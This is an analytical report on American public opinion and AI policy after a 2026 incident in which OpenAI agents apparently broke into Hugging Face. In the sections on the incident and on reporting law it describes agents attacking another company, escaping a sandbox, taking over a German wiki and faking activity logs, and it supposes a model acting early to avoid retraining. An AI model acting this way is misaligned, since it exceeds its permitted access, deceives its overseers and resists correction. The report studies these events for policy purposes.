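The best record of public opinion just before the break-in is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times. The second survey closed two days before OpenAI revealed its role in the break-in. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported that disclosure on 22 July. Only people who answered the second survey in its last few days, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, could have heard about it.

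The share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second. Given sampling error, the true change could have been between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 2. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, also within the margin of error.

The alarm in Washington over Claude Mythos came between the two surveys, but the public as a whole did not become more pessimistic about AI. People might have become more afraid of hacking in particular, which answers to a question about AI's overall impact could fail to show.

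However, the same surveys found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months. No single accident explains the rise, but electricity prices may have contributed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll from early 2026 in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%).

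### The same questions, before and after

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, provides the most useful comparison. It repeated a question from April 2025 and March 2026 about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
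| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points before the break-in and fell by 2 after it, a change small enough to be due to chance. Much of the earlier rise seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion, because their share fell by 7 points while the share expecting more good fell by only 4.

Overall confidence in AI was similarly flat over a longer period in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which compares a survey from November 2024 with one from August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in. Confidence was 46% both times, even though the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. Wider use had evidently not raised overall confidence, and the break-in had not pushed it below its 2024 level.

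Pollsters have also often asked, in varying words, whether AI is developing too fast. RealClearPolling gives a Fox News result from January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) have figures from February and May. Only the AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), dates from after the break-in.

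| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (voters) | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The October figure is in the middle of the earlier ones. But 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", and without them "too quickly" rises to 75%, well above AP-NORC's figure. Depending on which numbers one compares, worry about the pace of AI rose, fell or stayed the same. YouGov's own polls are also hard to compare. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks after the one in May, 59% of independents thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 69% in May.

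Navigator, another pollster, found a clearer increase. In the autumn, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025. The December poll came seven months before the break-in, so the increase may have come before it too.

### Fear of extinction

Polls reported in the autumn found that most Americans worried about AI's worst possible effects. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

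These figures show that concern was high, but not how much of it was new. People in Quinnipiac's poll also seemed more worried about human misuse of AI than about the kind of event that happened in July. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

Fear that AI will end humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If liberals, moderates and conservatives were equally numerous and moderates had not changed, the national figure would have risen by 6 points, and that figure alone would not show that the rise came from liberals.

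In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September, in a week of public warnings about the technology.

### A new party divide

From 2021, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew figures in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, which researches psychology and decision-making, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

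In 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In AP-NORC's poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In May, YouGov had found a smaller gap, with 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thinking so.

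The change of president is a likely reason why Democrats and Republicans swapped places on confidence in AI in the Rutgers surveys between November 2024, under Joe Biden, and August 2026, under Donald Trump. Trump then publicly rejected a slowdown in September, which gave Republicans a reason to see worry about AI as a Democratic position. Democrats may also worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust the government in charge of it. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that in early 2026 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and that more Democrats than Republicans were sceptical.

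A party divide could weaken the effect of later incidents, as it has with mass shootings. The split on AI is much newer than the one on guns, and so far Republicans and Democrats disagree more about how serious the danger is than about what to do about it. In Annenberg's second survey, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 80% of Democrats. Both figures had risen slightly since the winter.

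Support for some measures is too broad to come from one party. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About 39% of the people Annenberg interviewed were Republicans or leaned that way. If the share was the same in Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Republicans would have supported the standards even if everyone who didn't support them was a Republican.

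Cross-party action therefore looks more plausible on testing and incident reports than on a general slowdown. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives in focus groups accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Participants also supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Politicians may be able to agree on a law without agreeing about extinction, although a president can still veto it.

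### What raised the worry?

Worry about job losses is the strongest candidate explanation for the rise in concern before July. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Among people with a job, the share concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup (2026) found a smaller increase in the share expecting fewer jobs over the next ten years, from 73% in 2025 to 79%. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 62% to 75%.

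Job fears might still partly reflect a broader dislike of AI, because people who dislike it for other reasons may answer every question about it more negatively, including the one on jobs. Quinnipiac found a 10-point rise over the same period in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education. Voters worry about privacy too. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

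The break-in cannot have caused any of this earlier rise. Any effect it had would appear only in later polls, but most of the autumn polls came out after the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development on 12 September. That endorsement may also have affected public worry. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that could describe the incident, the leaders' statements or both.

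Only 24% of people told Quinnipiac that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders. But people also had reason to believe the leaders' warnings, because a company that warns against its own product is speaking against its apparent interest, and rivals seldom agree in public. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the following week in which most Americans believed the warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

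The incident could also have raised public worry indirectly, through the leaders' warnings. Amodei cited it in his call for a slowdown, which may have worried people who had never heard of Hugging Face. If so, treating the warnings as a rival explanation would understate the incident's effect.

### What the focus groups suggest

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, nearly measured the effect of the story itself. It played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The message it tested in late July relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, and was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

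Engagious then replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in and tested the new version on 13 and 20 August. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect", including among conservatives. Many participants were horrified, and some brought up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People who had considered talk of AI catastrophe fearmongering could now connect it to a real event.

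Engagious changed more than the story between the two rounds. It also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. It did not assign people to the two versions at random, and its purpose was to find a message that builds support for safety rules. The result is a reason to run a proper experiment, but it falls far short of measuring the effect of changing the story.

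Most participants had not heard of the break-in before they arrived, three or four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and this may be a more useful finding. Even a very persuasive event can leave national polls almost unchanged if few people know about it. As an invented example, suppose 20% of Americans had heard of the break-in and it turned one in five of them from unworried to worried. National worry would rise by 4 points (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Annenberg's comparison of two surveys has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so it could easily miss a change that size.

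### How researchers could separate the causes

Daily polling would be most useful for showing when worry changed. If a pollster asks 200 people the same question every day, it collects 1,400 answers in the week before an event and the same number in the week after. Assuming simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 percentage points. A jump in the last week of July would suggest that the break-in raised worry, while a jump in mid-September would suggest that the leaders' warnings did. Daily polling is poor at detecting the effect of slow causes, such as job fears, or separating the effects of two events in the same week.

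Survey experiments can separate the effects of possible causes of worry that occur at the same time. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about the break-in, the leaders' warnings, job losses, data centres or something unrelated to AI, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups must be due to the stories or chance. If about half of people are worried, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 8,000 across all five groups.

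An experiment measures a story's effect on people who have just read it carefully. To estimate its effect on the country, researchers would also need to know how many people saw the story in ordinary life and how long the effect lasted. They could measure how long it lasted by interviewing the same people repeatedly. Annenberg's 1,241 returning participants would be a good group to start with, because their views from before the break-in are already on record.

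### Worry, priorities and votes

People who worry about AI may still care more about other problems, and AI ranked low when pollsters asked Americans to compare it with them. AI looks much more pressing when pollsters ask about it alone. In AP-NORC's survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

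In a conversation published by The Argument in June, the pollster Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI a more prominent issue for the public, and worried that it would take a crisis. The break-in in July evidently did not have that effect, since hardly anyone named technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's next two polls.

Voters who did put AI first had no obvious party to choose. An ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October found that about half trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 57% thought AI was bad for society. It also reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems, compared with 65% who feared large job losses. The break-in and Mythos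 may both have contributed to the hacking figure, and possibly ordinary cybercrime did too.

In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Many of these people were Democrats who would have voted against the president's party anyway, so the result does not mean that AI cost Republicans votes in the November congressional elections.

Data centres probably influenced votes more than rogue agents did. The ABC poll found 66% opposed to building new data centres, and the Associated Press reported in October that they had become prominent in major races. Data centres affect local electricity supplies and often need permission from politicians whom residents can vote out, whereas voters who feared AI agents had no similar local decision to hold politicians responsible for.

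All these polls were taken before the election, so they cannot show how anyone voted. One way to test for an effect on votes would be to compare places with and without planned data centres, and check whether candidates who opposed the centres did better than their party usually does there. The break-in was national news, so its effect cannot be tested by comparing places.

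## Should anyone rely on a warning shot to bring action on AI?

The break-in at Hugging Face changed how some AI companies worked but barely affected American public opinion, and by December 2026 it had led to no binding standard for containing AI agents. People who worry about AI had argued for years about how much such an event would change. Many of them expect governments to do little until a disaster that everyone can see.

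Some argue that legislators struggle to justify a definite cost today by pointing to an uncertain harm later. After an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to a failure instead of a forecast. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check every order for dangerous viruses, and the industry supports making these checks compulsory. But in 2026 a bill to require them sat in a congressional committee for more than seven months, with no recent attack to make it urgent.

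But governments have sometimes acted on AI without a disaster. ChatGPT and Claude Mythos each led to an American executive order within a year, though one order was short-lived and the other mostly voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is a stronger example, because it is binding and no AI catastrophe came before it.

### Will a warning come in time?

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises against waiting for a clear warning. It argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy attempt to take power that left time to stop it, so any disaster humanity survives would come from a much weaker system. It also argues that danger need not grow in proportion to ability, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

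Two features of current AI make early warnings more likely than this suggests. Models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a model might attempt something dangerous and fail because it lacked one skill. Companies also replace their models often, and a model that expected retraining to change its goals might act before it could succeed. The July break-in is evidence that some failures come early, but much weaker evidence that another will come just before AI can do irreversible harm.

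Other people think no warning shot is needed. Politicians could wait for an unsafe medicine to kill people before they acted, because they were unlikely to be among the dead. But if AI could kill everyone, it could kill politicians too, and those who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish them.

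The trouble with this example is that governments that took nuclear weapons seriously built them, and the two rivals never agreed on how to give them up. When President Trump rejected an AI slowdown in September 2026, he similarly argued that whoever wins with AI wins. A leader who believes that a technology is extremely powerful can conclude that the greatest danger is falling behind a rival.

### Will people recognise it?

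Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event persuades only people who already know what it would mean. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Elmore imagines that an AI in charge of intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it has decided this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of those still interested are arguing about end-of-life care.

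Elmore's own warning shot was ChatGPT. Elmore already knew that many linguists had expected human-level conversation to be hard for a computer, and so saw the chatbot as a sign that dangerous AI might be close. Millions of other people tried ChatGPT without drawing that conclusion, but Elmore left a job in another field and started campaigning within months.

Engagious' focus groups are some evidence against Elmore's view, because a short account of the July break-in seemed to persuade people who had mostly never heard of it. But several participants mentioned films such as *Terminator*, so films may have prepared them. Researchers could test this better by explaining loss of control to a random half of a group, telling everyone about a real incident a week later, and comparing how the two halves reacted.

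The essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, argues that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event. After a near miss, one person concludes that disaster was close, while another concludes that the danger was exaggerated because nothing terrible happened. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened its users. Many people found the threats funny because the chatbot had no way to carry them out, and "Sydney" became a joke after Microsoft patched it.

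Gwern adds that companies have an incentive to treat such behaviour as a minor bug. Investigations of plane crashes and industrial explosions often find a series of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed.

One remedy is to decide in advance what will count as a warning shot. Before anyone knows whose product will be involved, a company can write down which behaviour would make it stop training a model, and a legislature can list the events that companies must report. The wording has to be precise. According to Elmore, people in AI safety had agreed that they would want to shut everything down if an AI deceived its makers about its goals. When an experiment at Anthropic produced behaviour of this kind, experts disagreed about whether it was what they had meant.

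OpenAI's response to the July break-in partly contradicts Gwern. The company had every reason to call the attack a minor bug, but called it a warning shot and paused some of its training. But Kate Klonick interpreted much the same evidence as a sign of an ordinary company cutting corners.

### Does alarm lead to good measures?

People may also take a warning seriously but choose the wrong remedy. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Governments missed a real opportunity after COVID-19 when they did not ban the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

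The supplement also discusses the American invasion of Iraq, which had little connection to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and used the attacks to do so. Politicians who were equally well prepared might use a modest AI disaster to ban developing superintelligence. The example is an uncomfortable model because it shows that preparation helps bad policies as much as good ones.

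A milder version of the strategy is to use each incident to promote measures that would have addressed it. Supporters of this approach think the July break-in had limited political effect because one AI company's agents had hacked another AI company, and few people felt the effects. If the victim had been a hospital or an airport, supporters would have had a much stronger case for incident reports and legal liability.

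Opponents of action on AI can use incidents too, as Republican legislatures did when they loosened gun laws after mass shootings. Campaigners who exaggerate a small incident to help their bill also make the next incident easier to dismiss.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the underlying problem as an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report favours laws that produce evidence first. Under these laws, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies say.

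A law that mainly gathers evidence makes sense for anyone who is unsure how dangerous AI is and expects to learn more in time to act. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive evidence to arrive too late, so to them such a law is another way of waiting. Both sides could still support drafting stricter measures now, so that a law passed within weeks of an incident would draw on years of expert work instead of being written in haste.

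### Is it wrong to hope for one?

Some campaigners have said openly that they hope for a warning shot. Elmore calls this callous and objects that it distracts them from their purpose of preventing disasters. The victims would not have agreed to suffer for the campaign. It would be hard to tell their families that experts had known of the danger but assumed the public would not understand it until somebody died.

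Even a person who cares only about the total number of deaths has no good reason to hope for a disaster that serves as a warning. Suppose a disaster killed 10,000 people but made a later one, which would kill a billion, less likely. On average, it would save as many lives as it took if it lowered the chance of the later disaster by just 0.001 percentage points. But it might raise that chance by the same amount or more if governments reacted by racing to build defensive AI, and nobody can forecast such small effects.

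People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one. They can also make a danger vivid without hurting anybody, through realistic scenarios, exercises for officials and demonstrations in which a model attacks a dummy network. Elmore points out that the work needed to make a warning shot effective is the same work campaigners should do if none comes, so relying on one saves them no effort.

### What would an international agreement need?

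A comparison of past crises suggests five conditions under which a warning is more likely to lead to an international agreement. In the best example, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the gases responsible.

| Condition | Ozone layer, 1985–87 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | The UN Environment Programme had prepared the ground | Partly met |
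| Clear attribution | Scientists had suspected the gases since 1974 | Partly met |
| Harm across borders | Ozone loss threatened people in many countries | Barely met |
| Political alignment | The American government and a leading producer backed a treaty | Not met |
| Available solutions | The producer, DuPont, had profitable substitutes | Partly met |

Several countries have institutes that test AI models, and the OECD tracks news reports of AI incidents. But no global body has both the technical expertise and the standing to bring rival countries together and draft a treaty, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did after Chernobyl.

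Attribution was easy in July because OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It would have been much harder if an unknown person had been running an open-weight model. Disputes over the origin of COVID-19 show how uncertainty about a cause can damage cooperation.

AI incidents have crossed borders but have done little harm so far. In the spring of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. That incident did not give other governments the kind of shared problem that radioactive fallout did.

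Political alignment is the weakest point. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. There was some movement elsewhere. China's *Qiushi* essay warned of a threat to human survival, and Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American elections, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

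Governments could already write some solutions into an agreement, such as incident reports, outside audits and security standards for tests. But they have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, which let companies give up CFCs and still make money. A company that gives up its most powerful AI model has nothing as profitable to sell instead.

These scores can help identify what is missing, but they are not a forecast, because the five conditions overlap and come from a few famous cases whose outcomes were already known. COVID-19 caused enormous harm across borders, and the World Health Organization already existed, but countries still took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States stayed out of it.

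### How incident reporting works

Officials can prepare for AI incidents by making sure they get reports of what goes wrong after a model is released. They need these reports because, as Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out, tests before release cannot reveal everything a model will do in use.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table applies them to the two laws that matter most for the largest AI companies. The European column covers the duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Californian column covers SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

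| Design choice | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal to learn or to hold someone responsible? | Both | Mainly to gather evidence, with civil penalties for violations |
| Who reports, and to whom? | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Developers and the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Safety, rights or security? | Mainly safety and rights | Safety, and stolen models that lead to injury |
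| How far must a risk have turned into harm? | Serious harm | Usually death, injury or catastrophe |
| Compulsory or voluntary? | Compulsory | Compulsory for developers |
| Who knows who reported? | The Commission, which may confirm it publicly | The state, which keeps reports confidential |
| What happens next? | Questions, inspections and possible fines | State review, and yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 |

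The first choice affects most of the others, because people report fewer mistakes if they expect punishment. American aviation therefore has separate reporting systems. Airlines must report serious accidents to the regulator, but pilots and other staff can report smaller problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names, and the regulator usually cannot use a report to punish anyone. NASA's programme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

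American railways copied the NASA programme with much less success, and only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the programme would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and share little technical information. Employees might be more willing than their companies to report, but AI companies have almost no unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes.

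Compulsory reporting can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. In states that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

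### Did the July break-in have to be reported?

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
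- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The first three kinds clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small. It is less clear whether the fourth applied, because it requires no actual harm. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Sixteen days after the hearing, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their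 activity logs. If the agents did so to mislead OpenAI, and if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the company may have had to report the incident.

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in.

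The European duty is also unclear in borderline cases. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

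OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, although that incident does not obviously meet the definition. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to a code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case, but the office that receives the report can still investigate and recommend a fine.

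### Who may investigate?

Someone outside a company has to be able to check its reports, because they contain only what the company knows and chooses to write. After the July break-in, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the failure, so they could explain much more about the agents than about the company.

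Public authorities can go further in seeking information from AI companies. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to AI developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. California's attorney general can seek OpenAI's internal records through the state's lawsuit. But both are looking for violations, so a company has good reason to let its lawyers decide what to say.

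AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The board avoids part of this problem because it cannot regulate or fine anyone. It also lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim cite research that found this makes companies more willing to cooperate.

California came a little closer to investigating AI accidents in September, when it became the third state with a law on independent AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia. But auditors check whether a company follows its procedures, which is different from working out why an accident happened.

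### What reporting can do for near misses

Near misses are useful mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

Suppose an AI company had 300 near misses for every harmful incident and could expect one harmful incident a year. It would have about 25 near misses a month, and chance would usually move that number by only about 5 either way. If the danger doubled, the company would have about 50 near misses the next month, and the change would be obvious. If it counted only harmful incidents, it could take many years to distinguish a rise from one a year to two from bad luck. The calculation assumes that near misses and harmful incidents rise together, and nobody knows the true ratio for AI.

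The AI Act never mentions near misses, but Hennis notes that companies that signed the code of practice must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They don't have to give anyone outside the company a list of those near misses. The only near misses SB 53 covers are cases of the kind of deception described above, though it also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

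If the threshold for reporting were much lower, officials might receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the important one. Judging companies by their number of reports could also punish careful ones, which find more of their own failures. Reports might rise only because staff had become better at noticing problems.

A reporting rule also cannot reveal incidents that a company has failed to notice. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warns that other developers may have had similar escapes even if they have disclosed none.

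Reporting may also make officials more aware of AI risks than the public is. California's reports are exempt from its public records law, and the yearly summaries will not name companies. This protects trade secrets and may encourage companies to be frank. But officials could learn of an alarming series of near misses that voters never hear about, and would then have to decide whether to act without public pressure.
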